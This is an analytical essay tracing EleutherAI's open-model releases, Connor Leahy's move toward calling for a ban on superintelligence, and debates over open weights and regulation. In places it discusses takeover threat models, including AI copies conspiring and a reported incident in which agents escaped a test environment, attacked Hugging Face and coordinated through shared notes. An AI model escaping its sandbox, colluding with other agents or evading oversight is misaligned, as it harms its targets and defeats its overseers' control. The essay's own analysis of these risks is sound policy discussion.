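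The group had become good at image generation partly by finding uses for other people's models. On 19 July 2021 OpenAI published several image models. According to EleutherAI, OpenAI was willing to release them only because it believed they could not draw anything outside the categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Six days later a developer called RiversHaveWings showed that they could. The models make a picture by removing noise in many small steps. RiversHaveWings steered each step using CLIP, another OpenAI model, which scores how well a picture matches a caption. People could then describe a picture in words and get a rough version of it without paying to train an expensive model.

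OpenAI had judged the models by what they could do alone, but within a week an outsider had produced a new ability by combining them with something else. EleutherAI's members could not predict such combinations for their own models either. This is good evidence that a developer may misjudge what it is releasing, though an image generator is very different from the systems that worried the critics.

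They had less evidence that Stability had brought AGI closer, and acknowledged that, as far as they knew, the company had not made much progress on algorithms. But they feared that another well-funded competitor would make everyone hurry, and that a company publishing most of its models would make it harder to enforce a future halt to capabilities research. Biderman has unintentionally given some support to the first half of their case. While praising open-source researchers to the US Senate, she called them AI's "core innovation engine" and cited the algorithms behind Stable Diffusion.

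EleutherAI's share of the blame for Stability's work is also hard to judge. Mostaque might have found his staff elsewhere, and Leahy could not decide where volunteers went next. But the critics reported that several people in AI safety, including Dan Hendrycks, the founder of the Center for AI Safety, had privately warned Leahy that an open-source collective would be hard to control.

### How much safety research came of it

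The critics also thought that EleutherAI had produced little worthwhile alignment research while Leahy led it. They wrote that most of its papers were about capabilities and that its alignment work was of mixed quality. They suspected this was partly because EleutherAI needed to please sponsors such as CoreWeave, which had provided computing power and then sold access to the models.

They did credit EleutherAI with helping other people's safety research. GPT-J was widely used in AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's lab and in the work on editing facts that Leahy had praised. That outside research matters more for judging open release than the group's own papers do, because the group published the weights so that outsiders could do research.

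While training GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI members saved copies of the partly trained model so that safety and interpretability researchers could study how it changed. They offered the copies to anyone who asked, but by the time of the second retrospective they had received "zero serious requests". The need to ask may have put some people off. In December 2022 the group published Pythia, a set of smaller models it had designed for this kind of research. Within a week, two papers had cited it and about a dozen people had written to say they were excited about it.

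The largest Pythia model had 13 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-NeoX-20B. For this kind of study, researchers seem to have cared more about a consistent set of well-documented models than about size. That weakens the safety case for publishing the largest model a group can build, although some abilities appear only at larger sizes.

### Whether Leahy changed his mind for good reasons

Leahy had withheld his GPT-2 copy in 2019, argued for publishing models in 2021 and adopted strict secrecy in 2022. The critics concluded that nobody could count on Conjecture's policy to last. In the discussion that followed, they said he had moved from one extreme to the other "without any substantial new evidence" and with little public explanation. They offered the cynical interpretation that he had favoured openness while it brought him money and admiration, and secrecy once he worked with more cautious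 people.

One EA Forum reader called this a poor criticism, arguing that people ought to change their minds and that attacking them for it would discourage others from doing so in public. Another reader did not know whether Leahy had changed his mind or had been unsure all along without admitting it. Someone who had known Conjecture's founders in EleutherAI's early days, and who acknowledged being Leahy's friend, shared some of the disappointment with the company's research but was not persuaded by the attacks on his character.

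The critics exaggerated the reversal. EleutherAI had never promised to publish everything, and Leahy had explained his reasons for secrecy at length in 2022. But most of those reasons would have applied equally in 2021. He seems to have given old considerations more weight, which can be sensible, but it is fair to ask why he had been so confident before.

Conjecture's leaders called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point, but they objected to its treatment of the early releases. They wrote that publishing small models before Chinchilla had been a close decision, and that the critics had called it rash while conceding that Leahy's arguments were plausible. The critics reworded that passage but still thought EleutherAI should at least have given selected researchers access before releasing a model to everyone.

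When critics accused Conjecture of speeding up AI, it replied that they were blaming the wrong people. It believed OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because the market demanded it. The critics agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic had done far more than Conjecture to intensify the race, but said this did not excuse Conjecture.

The reply did not mention Stability AI and is a partial answer at best, because competition can make a company move faster even if it would have pursued the same goal anyway. Conjecture's secrecy policy was based on the assumption that a small group's discoveries could help careless developers, so its leaders could not consistently argue that small groups made no difference.

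Readers were divided over the critique, which at one point had a net score of 154 on the EA Forum and only 24 on LessWrong. Those votes were mostly about Conjecture, and neither they nor Leahy's consistency is evidence of how EleutherAI's models affected the pace of AI.

### How long missing code and data delayed others

Ben Cottier, who wrote the Rethink Priorities study of how models like GPT-3 spread, came closer to measuring this. He estimated how much OpenAI had slowed other developers by keeping its training code private, and how much the lack of a suitable public data set had delayed EleutherAI. He thought each range in brackets was 90 per cent likely to contain the true value.

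| Published or withheld | GPT-NeoX-20B | Meta's OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training code, withheld | Delayed by 2 months (1 to 6 months) | Delayed by 2 weeks (1 to 6 weeks) |
| Large data sets and the code to prepare them, unavailable | Delayed by 4 weeks (1 to 10 weeks) | The Pile may have saved more than a week |
| GPT-3's training settings, published | Saved 2 weeks (0 to 6 weeks) | No separate estimate |

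The last row concerns choices such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. EleutherAI could not afford to try many values on a model with 20 billion parameters. According to *GPT-NeoX-20B*, the team chose a rate between those OpenAI had published for GPT-3 models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Cottier thought knowing all such settings saved someone copying GPT-3 about 8 per cent of the computing cost.

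These are one researcher's best guesses, and the two-month figure may be too high. Cottier based it on the more than a year that EleutherAI worked on its training code. But the group was also waiting for CoreWeave's hardware during much of that time, so with ready-made code it might just have waited longer for the machines. After the hardware arrived, members needed two more weeks to get the unfamiliar network connections working, and code written for OpenAI's computers might not have prevented that delay.

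If the estimates are roughly right, withholding code delays a group of part-time volunteers by months but a large company by only weeks. This supports EleutherAI's argument that secrecy does little to stop the richest actors. It also means secrecy can keep a model away from less wealthy people for a while, which would matter if any of them were dangerous.

Cottier was 90 per cent confident that publishing training code a year or more after a model first appeared would bring forward the leading developers' next models by no more than a month, because they already had their own code. He thought open weights would help people get better results on particular tasks but do little to speed up the training of more capable models, which depended more on computing power and skilled staff.

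Leahy was more concerned about what the leading developers published themselves. A new method that made training much more efficient could help even their closest rivals, while code for an old model would not. This reasoning fits Conjecture's decision to guard new techniques, and it also suggests that EleutherAI's copies of existing models did little to speed up the leaders. Leahy could therefore have consistently defended both guarding the techniques and releasing the copies.

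Cottier estimated technical help, but the critics also worried about money and attention. His figures do not include the effect of a popular image generator on investors, or of a well-funded newcomer on its rivals.

### The missing comparison

By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B had fallen from being the largest freely available language model in the world to a three-way tie for sixth place, and the largest was as big as GPT-3. EleutherAI may have made little difference in the long run because others were going to publish large models anyway, or it may have encouraged them to do so. Meta had used part of the Pile, and Biderman had worked on BigScience's model, but no one can observe what would have happened without EleutherAI.

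The evidence is therefore strongest that EleutherAI helped other developers train models, gave safety researchers models to study, and supplied staff to both Stability AI and Conjecture. Judging whether its overall effect was good would require comparing the safety research that open models made possible with how much sooner they brought dangerous systems. By that measure, a release that brings such systems a month closer is worthwhile only if it gives safety researchers more than a month's worth of extra progress. Cottier estimated some of the time lost, but nobody had measured the progress gained, and Trazzi could only guess at it.

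## 2023 to 2024: from keeping secrets to calling for a ban

In March 2023 Leahy stepped down from EleutherAI's leadership and signed an open letter that asked every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful models for six months. In 2022 he had thought it "hopeless" to ask people not to build AI. By the end of 2024 he supported a plan for governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years.

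### The handover and the pause letter

Leahy wrote in his farewell that he was "needed elsewhere" and would give his full attention to Conjecture. In the same post, EleutherAI said that many more groups now wanted to train and release large models, so its researchers could do the research they had wanted such models for, including interpretability.

Leahy had come to doubt that work. In a talk at MIT that month, he argued that using interpretability to make superintelligence safe faced serious barriers, and that by default the research would probably be dangerous on balance. He posted the talk on LessWrong in August. EleutherAI's safety argument for publishing weights is much weaker for someone who thinks interpretability research may do harm.

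The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, organised the pause letter. The signatories asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, and to develop shared safety rules in the meantime. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories by 29 March. They included Leahy and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, who both ran companies that had hired many EleutherAI members.

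Leahy is the only EleutherAI founder known to have signed the letter. Fortune and *FLI open letter*, a LessWrong post with the letter's text, name only a few prominent people and do not mention Black, Gao or anyone on the institute's staff. A name on the full list would not be proof, because one reader of the post warned that the organisers had done too little to keep out false signatures. Belrose, EleutherAI's head of interpretability, later argued publicly against a pause.

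### Cognitive emulation

A month before the letter, Conjecture had proposed a kind of AI that it thought people could build safely. EleutherAI had never worked out how to tell when a model had become dangerous, and the proposal started from that problem. Scaling laws do not predict which abilities a larger model will gain, and users were still finding new ones in GPT-3 long after OpenAI released it.

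Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, posted on 25 February 2023, suggested building systems whose limits would be clear from their design. Such a system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Engineers would work out the steps by which people reason, without copying the brain's cells, then build a component for each step and join the components together. Any component could be ordinary code or a neural network, as long as it did its own job and had no hidden side effects.

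Conjecture used "Magic" to mean any calculation that works without anyone knowing how, which includes most of what happens inside a large language model. It did not expect to eliminate Magic, but it wanted to use as little as possible and know exactly where it was. It compared this approach to the programming language Rust, which normally prevents certain memory errors. A programmer who needs to bypass that protection must mark the code "unsafe", so anyone checking the program knows where to look.

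The finished system would have roughly human abilities and would fail in roughly human ways. As a test, Conjecture proposed that an organisation should be able to replace its people with these systems without behaving very differently. Societies have a lot of experience using laws and institutions to manage human limits, though Conjecture did not think people were especially safe. A careful user could then put many such systems to work on alignment before anyone deployed an AGI. Conjecture acknowledged that a malicious or negligent user could still cause a disaster.

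The proposal included no experiment or working component. Conjecture had reviewed the post under its infohazard policy, and it withheld most of the technical details because other developers were racing to build powerful AI. Several readers liked the idea but asked what the company planned to do. One complained that it had listed the qualities a safe system should have but left out the "how".

Another reader objected to the human comparison because companies are made of people, and their leaders were racing to build AI that might kill everyone. He concluded that society had evidently not learned to make groups of humans safe. The replacement test has a related problem. Institutions cope with people partly because people are slow and cannot be copied. Those limits would not apply to a program that reasons like a person but runs in a million copies, even if every copy passed the test.

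A system built from understandable parts might also be hard to understand. One reader took Conjecture to mean that general intelligence would emerge from interactions between fairly small components. If so, engineers would have to predict the interactions as well as the components, and Conjecture did not explain how.

Many of the doubts were about speed. Conjecture conceded that its method was a slower path to AGI. It likened its method to Deep Blue, a chess computer that relied on a great deal of human knowledge put in by engineers, and the faster path to AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself and played far better. A company that wanted the strongest system would presumably choose the faster path. One reader thought the project might have had a chance if it had started seven years earlier. Another defended it, arguing that few people were trying ideas that would either fail completely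 or succeed spectacularly.

A third asked how Conjecture expected anyone to adopt a weaker technology, and whether lawmakers would have to ban the alternative. If cognitive emulation was slower, it could not make the world safer unless something held everyone else back, so Conjecture also needed a political plan.

### What became of Conjecture

By June 2023 Conjecture had at least 22 employees, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. In December 2024 it published a roadmap for what it now called "cognitive software". LessWrong's list of posts connected with the company, which runs to that month, has no title announcing a working cognitive emulation. By early 2026 Conjecture was closing. Leahy said the company had ended after it switched to making products, according to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, Antoine Buteau's summary of Leahy's career and views.

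Conjecture's failure is weak evidence about whether cognitive emulation could work. A small company can run out of money or customers while pursuing a sound idea, and Conjecture's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell how far the research got. But three years passed without a public demonstration, as the sceptical readers had predicted. Without one, Leahy could not point to a safer technology that governments might allow in place of the one he wanted them to restrict.

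### Asking openly for a halt

By October 2023 Leahy was working with ControlAI to persuade governments to pause the development of AGI. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, he and Alfour described conversations with AI safety researchers, investors and politicians who privately said it would be great if progress towards AGI stopped. They complained that too many of these people thought a halt was unrealistic and so asked for something milder in public.

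Leahy had thought much the same in 2022, although he had said so openly. He and Alfour now argued that this kind of tact helped make a halt unrealistic, because politicians would not consider a measure that experts never requested. One reader replied that Leahy and Alfour should be open too, and should disclose any connection with ControlAI.

Leahy returned to this complaint in a podcast interview, *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 November 2024. He said that when people from the AI safety movement told officials in Washington that AI might kill everyone, the officials would ask whether to ban it, and the AI safety people would say no. Leahy wanted to "drive a wedge" between those who thought a careful company should be allowed to build AGI and those who, like him, thought no private company should.

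Leahy also said that many powerful people had never heard the case. One politician seemed astonished that Leahy was answering his questions and not trying to sell him anything. Such meetings gave Leahy some reason to think politicians would listen, but a politician who listens may still not vote for a ban, let alone persuade rival countries to join it.

### The argument of *The Compendium*

Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that arguments about AI risk were scattered across blog posts and interviews, often in technical language. He wanted to put them in one place for ordinary readers. In *The Compendium* (2024), Leahy, Alfour, Miotti, Shimi and Chris Scammell argued step by step from how developers build AI to why governments need to stop them.

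Leahy and colleagues began by claiming that developers can make AI more capable without understanding it, because progress depends mainly on money, computing power and data, and much less on new insights. Nobody has a theory of intelligence that could show where progress will stop, so they relied on the trend of AI matching people at more and more tasks. EleutherAI's founders had believed nearly the same thing in 2020.

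The next step in the argument, and the most important for timing, is that AI able to do everything a person can do on a computer can also do AI research. Leahy and colleagues therefore expected it to improve quickly until it was far beyond human control. Such a system would not have to hate people to be dangerous. Humans have wiped out many species while pursuing other aims, and Leahy and colleagues expected superintelligence to be just as indifferent to people.

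Some readers rejected this picture, in which human supervisors were like preschoolers checking the work of "a million Einsteins". One argued that people could probably keep AI reasonably well aligned by supervising it and scaling it up carefully. This reader expected a series of smaller gaps in ability, with smart scientists checking somewhat smarter ones who had to show all their working and pass extreme tests. This would work only if each generation of AI were trustworthy enough to help check the next, and it would be much harder if AI research suddenly sped up.

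Another reader compared AI to an army, noting that soldiers have weapons civilians cannot match, yet most countries do not suffer constant coups. A defender of *The Compendium* answered that a general who ordered a coup would need thousands of people to obey, and many would report him instead. Others asked why a billion copies of an AI model would find it any easier to conspire. Someone replied that the copies could share the same values and pass information to each other far more easily than people can.

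An incident in 2026 gave some support to that reply. Ashby (2026), in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*, summarises an interview in which Leahy described how OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The agents had left one another notes on a message board about weaknesses they had found. AI agents can evidently cooperate on something their developer did not want. But breaking into one company is much less than overthrowing a government, and the incident does not show whether such agents could stay united when their aims conflicted.

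One of the sceptics thought AI would more likely gain power gradually and legally than through a coup. He accepted that people might eventually have as little influence as stray dogs do now, though he hoped that law, trade or enhanced human minds would prevent it. He therefore objected mainly to the idea of a sudden collapse. A slower change would give governments more time to react, but there might be no obvious moment to stop.

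Leahy and his colleagues thought that controlling superintelligence would take Nobel-worthy discoveries and perhaps trillions of dollars, and they suspected there was not enough time. They concluded that someone had to slow the developers down, because safety research would not catch up on its own.

They did not expect the developers to slow down voluntarily. On the podcast Leahy divided the people driving the race into five groups:

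- utopians who want to build AGI first and use it for good
- large technology companies that want power
- accelerationists who believe new technology is always good
- a few zealots who would welcome the replacement of humanity
- opportunists who follow the money

He thought that the utopians had started the race, that technology companies now paid for most of it, and that anyone who refused to take part would be replaced by someone with fewer scruples. He therefore gave little weight to the head of an AI company who said the danger was manageable, just as he would ignore an oil executive who was relaxed about climate change. His caution is reasonable, but campaigners are also self-selected, since people who think the danger is small seldom go to work for ControlAI.

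Leahy thought a company head who wanted to stop should ask the president, the United Nations and the newspapers for help in stopping everyone at once, because only governments could remove the fear that a rival would carry on. This last step follows if the earlier ones are right, but not all of them need to be right to justify some government action. Someone who thought superintelligence had a one in ten chance of causing extinction might still want strict rules, though perhaps not a ban lasting decades.

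Readers also found factual mistakes. One reader calculated that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips draws as much power as about 121,000 American homes, not 1,000 as the authors had written. The authors promised to check the figure and corrected some other errors. None of these mistakes affected the main argument.

### What *A Narrow Path* would ban

*The Compendium* ended with modest suggestions, such as talking to friends and writing to politicians. One reader wondered whether he was supposed to leave a good job in AI safety to post on Twitter. The authors replied that public understanding was a bottleneck for any serious plan. They added that several of them supported the measures in *A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI had published in October 2024.

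That plan has three phases. In the first, countries pass laws and set up institutions to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, international bodies keep secret projects or rivalry between states from causing the system to collapse. In the third, scientists learn to measure intelligence and design powerful AI that people can control. The 20 years are meant to give scientists time to develop that science, but the plan does not guarantee that it will be ready by then.

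*Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024), a personal blog post, lists the four conditions the laws would have to meet. ControlAI later spelled out three of them in a brief for governments.

| Condition | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| No AIs improving AIs | AI systems could not develop or improve other AI systems, especially ones that humans had not written directly |
| No breakout | AI systems could not escape the environment assigned to them, or reach outside networks if the regulator judged that unsafe |
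| No unbounded AIs | Developers would need a strong argument that a system would not use its dangerous abilities |
| Limited general intelligence | AI systems could not become superhuman across general tasks |

The third condition clearly reflects Conjecture's influence. Conjecture intended cognitive emulation to produce systems with known limits, and *A Narrow Path* would require such limits whatever method a developer used.

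The blog post mostly criticised the first condition, which its author thought would be costly and unpopular without preventing many more disasters. When he raised this on LessWrong, someone replied on the plan's behalf that the condition applied only to "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than code written by people. This would exempt most software. But training a neural network is a form of mathematical optimisation, so another reader asked whether the definition covered ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. On its face, it does. The rule would still allow people to use ChatGPT, but a laboratory could not use it to help build the next model.

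Under the brief, an AI Safety Board would set the thresholds for licences and change them as the technology developed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposed a more specific system, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit training by the number of calculations involved. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what people were using them for. The agreement would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made the rules harder to enforce.

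Enforcement may be the hardest part. One reader of *A Narrow Path* thought its main weakness was that better algorithms would let people train dangerous systems without large data centres. Suppose a dangerous system now needs R₀ calculations to train, the law permits only T, and the number needed halves every d years. The limit works for a time t:

t = d × log₂(R₀ / T)

If the number halves every year, a fixed limit lasts 20 years only if it starts about a million times below the danger point. If the number halves every two years, starting about a thousand times below is enough. But nobody knows where the danger point is, and an early limit a million times below it might forbid a lot of harmless AI. A regulator could instead keep lowering the limit, or governments could restrict research that improves algorithms. Restricting research would impose on every laboratory the kind of secrecy that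 Conjecture had chosen for itself.

The same reader had his own plan for preventing catastrophe but shared the paper's aims. Another reader checked the introduction and judged that about half its factual claims had adequate support. For the claim that people could create AI to rival humanity, the introduction cited an article by someone who gave ChatGPT an IQ test. The reader thought the claim was probably true but said the article did not show it.

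### What Leahy says about published weights

Leahy's comments in a November 2024 interview suggested that the enforcement problem was worse than it had looked. The host, Gus Docker, assumed that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind would build the first AGI. Leahy thought this was the most likely outcome but would not be surprised if the first AGI came from open source. He said large companies avoid wild ideas because they have too much to lose, while thousands of independent people can each try something strange. When Docker asked which open-source work had impressed him, Leahy declined to say because he did not want to draw attention to it.

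He thought it was "already possible to build AGI with just the current tools", if someone knew how. With a great deal of luck, a dedicated group of hackers might do it using a few consumer graphics cards, some laptops and Llama 3, a language model whose weights Meta had published that year. In his view, Llama 3 had made AGI easier to build than Llama 2 had, and the world was already "past the event horizon in this regard".

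This was a much more pessimistic view of published weights than he had held in 2022, when he thought the optimists had the better case on current language models. He had no proof that the hackers could succeed, and he did not claim to know the method. But if he was right, a limit on large training runs would not stop everyone, because people could still download Llama 3 and experiment at home. He expected the first AGI to use perhaps a billion times more resources than necessary. Developers could halve the number of calculations about 30 times before they had removed that much waste.

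A supporter of *A Narrow Path* could accept all this and still want a ban. If companies with enormous data centres are the most likely to build superintelligence first, stopping them removes most of the immediate danger. But the case for 20 years of safety is weaker if a small group can build superintelligence by luck, and no government can recall weights that people have already copied. The second condition of *A Narrow Path* would probably make it very hard to publish the weights of a covered model in future, because a developer that published them could no longer keep the model in an assigned environment.

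### What changed between 2021 and 2024

Leahy's earlier releases conflict less with his later position than they seem to. In 2021 he and EleutherAI had argued that models of GPT-3's size would not end the world, and in 2024 he still thought nobody could turn GPT-3 into AGI. But he thought someone could turn a model as good as GPT-4 into AGI by building the right software around it. This gave him a rough threshold for when models become dangerous, which EleutherAI had left undefined, so he could defend publishing GPT-J and still think Meta had gone too far.

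Leahy also still distrusted companies. In 2021, EleutherAI complained that firms selling AI had reasons to play down its risks. In 2024, Leahy compared them to tobacco companies that asked for more studies of lung cancer to delay regulation. In both years, he also thought competition would keep any single developer from stopping.

Leahy gave up the belief that nobody could stop them all, and much of EleutherAI's case for release had depended on it. Someone who still thinks governments cannot stop them has much less reason to change sides, even if they share all of Leahy's fears.

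Leahy offered more argument than evidence for his change of mind. He compared the race to build AGI with the nuclear arms race, which states had at least partly learned to manage. But making nuclear bombs requires rare materials, while a model's weights fit on a memory stick, so the comparison works better for large data centres than for hackers with laptops.

### Who would hold the power

Someone would also have to enforce a ban, and one critic said that *The Compendium*'s chapter on governance could be read as "a manifesto for world domination". He doubted that its authors could achieve this, since he had seen fewer than a dozen people at protests for a pause. A more sympathetic reader described GUARD, the international laboratory proposed in *A Narrow Path*, as a new version of the Manhattan Project with "a ban on competitors". He suggested that industry might accept it more readily if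 GUARD could sell shares.

EleutherAI's founders had objected to leaving powerful AI to a few companies. An international laboratory with no legal rivals would concentrate control even further, and the officials who decided what others could build would have a strong incentive to protect the laboratory. A ban could also preserve the lead of companies that already had good models, because newcomers would have to meet rules that did not exist when those companies started.

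In *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI answers that countries should agree on the system together, because one country imposing it on the rest would bring its own dangers. When Docker asked Leahy whether anyone should ever build superintelligence, Leahy said this was not his decision. He thought humanity should decide democratically, and that it was close to evil for a company to make the choice by building it first. These are reasonable answers to the charge that ControlAI wants power for itself, but they do not explain how citizens would control an international laboratory or what would happen if a large country voted against the ban.

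The replies also depend on what states think is in their interest. In August 2026, according to Ashby, Leahy argued that superintelligence would be "an adversary" and would destroy whichever nation built it. Leaders who believed this would have a reason to keep the ban even if they didn't trust one another. But a leader who expected to control superintelligence would see more to gain from a secret project once everyone else had stopped.

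## 2023 to 2026: EleutherAI's policy work for open models

While Leahy was coming to support a ban, his successors at EleutherAI were asking governments to accommodate open models. They turned the collective into a non-profit institute in March 2023, and by July they were objecting to part of a European law.

### Why the volunteers became an institute

By 2023 many of EleutherAI's core members had left for other jobs or started their own organisations. Most of the rest could not keep doing advanced research on top of a forty-hour working week. When EleutherAI announced the institute, it called this the biggest obstacle to its work. Leahy had faced a similar problem in 2021 and started a company. His successors instead relied on donations and grants, and kept the Discord server public. More than twenty regular contributors were now doing research full-time.

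The Decoder listed the funders at the time as Stability AI, Hugging Face, the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda, the design software company Canva, and Nat Friedman, who had also invested in Conjecture. Stability published models, Hugging Face hosted them, and CoreWeave and Lambda rented out processors that could run them, so all four stood to gain if governments left open models alone. That is a reason to look closely at what the institute said about the burdens of regulation, but the funding does not explain its views, because EleutherAI had argued for open models since 2021. EleutherAI now names its research partners on its website but not its funders, so it is unclear who pays for its work today.

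Because other groups were now publishing models as big as GPT-3, EleutherAI concentrated on studying models instead of training the largest one. *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther* says interpretability appealed to the institute partly because machine-learning researchers could take it up easily. The institute also maintained the Evaluation Harness, which runs the same tests on different models and became the standard tool for measuring open ones. Its research now depended on others also being free to publish their models.

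### The EU AI Act

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act, an EU law to regulate AI. The Parliament's draft imposed duties on developers of foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many tasks. EleutherAI agreed with much of the draft, including its emphasis on documentation and its requirement to check whether training data was suitable. But it objected that the draft did not distinguish between Google, a small non-profit and a hobbyist who fine-tuned a model at home.

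Its best example was Pythia, a set of models for which EleutherAI had saved 154 copies of each model at different points in training. With other variants, there were more than 5,000 copies in total. As EleutherAI read the draft, every copy would count as a separate model and need its own tests and paperwork. At one working day per copy, this work would take one person about 20 years. Developers would also have had to report environmental data about the computers they trained on. EleutherAI did not own its computers, and the companies that did regarded some of those figures as trade secrets.

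These are good examples of rules that only large firms could meet. Writing 5,000 reports on half-trained copies of weak models would make nobody safer. But lawmakers could fix that by asking for one report on the whole set. The examples don't show that developers who publish a model should be exempt from testing it.

In July EleutherAI set out its requests in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a position paper it wrote with Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future. The six organisations asked that the law not regulate people just for collaborating on open-source components or posting them publicly. They also asked that it let researchers run limited tests in real-world conditions, and that its requirements for foundation models depend on how people developed and used them.

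They gave separate arguments about safety and competition. On safety, they argued that outsiders can find faults in open systems. Their example was Lensa, an app that turned users' photographs into glamorous portraits and tended to sexualise women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, which was trained on the open data set LAION-5B, so a reporter was able to search the data and find specific images that encouraged this behaviour.

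The example supports publishing data more than publishing weights, since the reporter could have done the same search even if Stability had kept the model private. Bias also shows up in ordinary use, and a developer can correct it in the next version. But if a model could help someone make a weapon, people might not find out until someone had used it to make one.

On competition, the organisations pointed out that others can adapt a public model for a fraction of what it cost to train. Of the 20 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub, only two belonged to large technology companies. The main objection is that harmful adaptation is cheap too. Fine-tuning can help a small company improve a model's German, but it can also be used to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests.

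In the final Act, European lawmakers accepted the six organisations' argument about burdens, but only for weaker models. According to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, developers of open-source general-purpose models are exempt from some of the duties that began to apply in August 2025. This exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

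### Biderman's statement to the Senate forum

Later in 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, held a series of private forums to help senators decide how to legislate on AI. Biderman's written statement to one forum, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, asked mainly for public money and clearer law. She wanted the Department of Energy to sponsor more AI research, and she wanted funding for the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers computing power. EleutherAI, the Canadian institute Mila and LAION already shared a grant of time on the government's largest supercomputer. Biderman said this was the only major grant on that machine for research to advance AI.

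Much of her case was about national leadership. Of the five largest published language models, she wrote, only the smallest came from the United States. No American university had trained a language model with 20 billion parameters or more, while five institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had. She also described Minerva, a mathematical model that Google had built in 2022 but did not let mathematicians use. When she told a workshop that EleutherAI was reproducing it, a dozen academics came up to thank her.

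The appeal to catch up with China is not a safety argument, and someone worried about catastrophe might draw the opposite conclusion from it, because it treats AI as a race, which Leahy and his colleagues consider a large part of the danger. Publishing a model is also a poor way to stay ahead of another country, since that country can download it too. Biderman could reply that she was asking for research capacity, and that universities with their own computers could study models without joining the race. That is true if they use the computers for interpretability research, but not if they use them to train a bigger model.

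The National Science Foundation opened a pilot version of the research resource in January 2024. President Biden had ordered the pilot the previous October, so Biderman's statement probably had little to do with its opening.

On safety, Biderman argued that closed models also have dangers, which outsiders cannot see. She wrote that the safety filters companies advertised were easy to bypass, and that companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested their models' limits. If a developer publishes the training data, anyone can check whether a model's output repeats that data or is made up. She did not want AI to be widely used while only its developers, and auditors they had approved, could examine it.

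She had a strong case against trusting companies to check themselves. But even weak filters on a closed model stop some people, while anyone can remove the filters from a downloaded model. Open models aren't necessarily safer just because closed ones can be unsafe.

She most wanted senators to remember that nobody knew how copyright law applied to training data. She said that every month she spoke to another organisation that wanted to be more open but held back because of this uncertainty. EleutherAI had some experience of the problem because it had included books from a file-sharing site in the Pile. It has since helped build the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text.

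### The federal inquiry into open weights

In October 2023 Biden also told the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful models and to recommend a policy. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, invited public comments in February 2024. The inquiry could have led to restrictions on what American developers published.

EleutherAI told the NTIA that restrictions on open models would have serious drawbacks and comparatively little benefit, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. It argued that people who run a model themselves can control what it does, study its internal behaviour while they use it, and check the training data for signs that it is unsafe for their purpose. A clinic or a benefits office could also use an open model without sending private records to a company.

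MIRI, where Shlegeris worked when he changed Leahy's mind about GPT-2, told the NTIA that nobody can take back a model after publishing its weights (MIRI, 2024). This was the main objection to open models. But MIRI agreed with EleutherAI that the models of 2024 were probably not powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and that independent research was an important reason to make them more open.

MIRI was more concerned about the precedent for future models. Like Conjecture in 2023, it argued that nobody could reliably predict a model's abilities before training it or find them all afterwards, because people kept getting more out of finished models through better prompts, added software and fine-tuning. A model that seemed harmless at release might therefore become dangerous a year later, and the company could withdraw it if it ran behind an API.

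A simple calculation helps to show where the two sides differ. Suppose publishing a model brings a benefit b each month, and its developer is thinking of waiting T months. Let p be the probability that the model would cause a harm H if published, and q the probability that, if it is dangerous, people would discover this during the delay and keep it private. Waiting is worthwhile if:

q × p × H > b × T

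EleutherAI thought that existing models had large benefits and added little risk. MIRI expected both p and H to grow, and if H includes human extinction, even a small p can justify a long delay. EleutherAI's argument about scrutiny implies a lower q, because a company's staff may learn little by waiting if nobody else can examine the model. MIRI's doubts about testing also imply a lower q. If no available test can find the danger, a delay of a few months achieves nothing, and the choice is whether to publish the model at all.

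Developers could raise q by letting selected outsiders study the weights without posting them online. MIRI wanted investment in ways for researchers to continue this work without direct access to the weights of more capable models. Such arrangements would weaken the safety argument for open release, but they would not satisfy EleutherAI, which has always wanted to reach people whom no company would select. Weights shared with a limited group can also leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did in 2023.

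The NTIA responded that July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), after receiving 332 comments. It assessed marginal risk, the danger that an open model adds beyond what closed models and other technology already pose. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to monitor for growing risks and be ready to act. This was close to a win for EleutherAI, since developers could continue to publish model weights.

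The NTIA admitted that this approach had a gap, because evidence of danger might arrive only after someone had built or released a dangerous model. The agency agreed with MIRI that a developer cannot withdraw published weights, so officials who were watching closely might stop the next release but could do nothing about a dangerous model that was already out.

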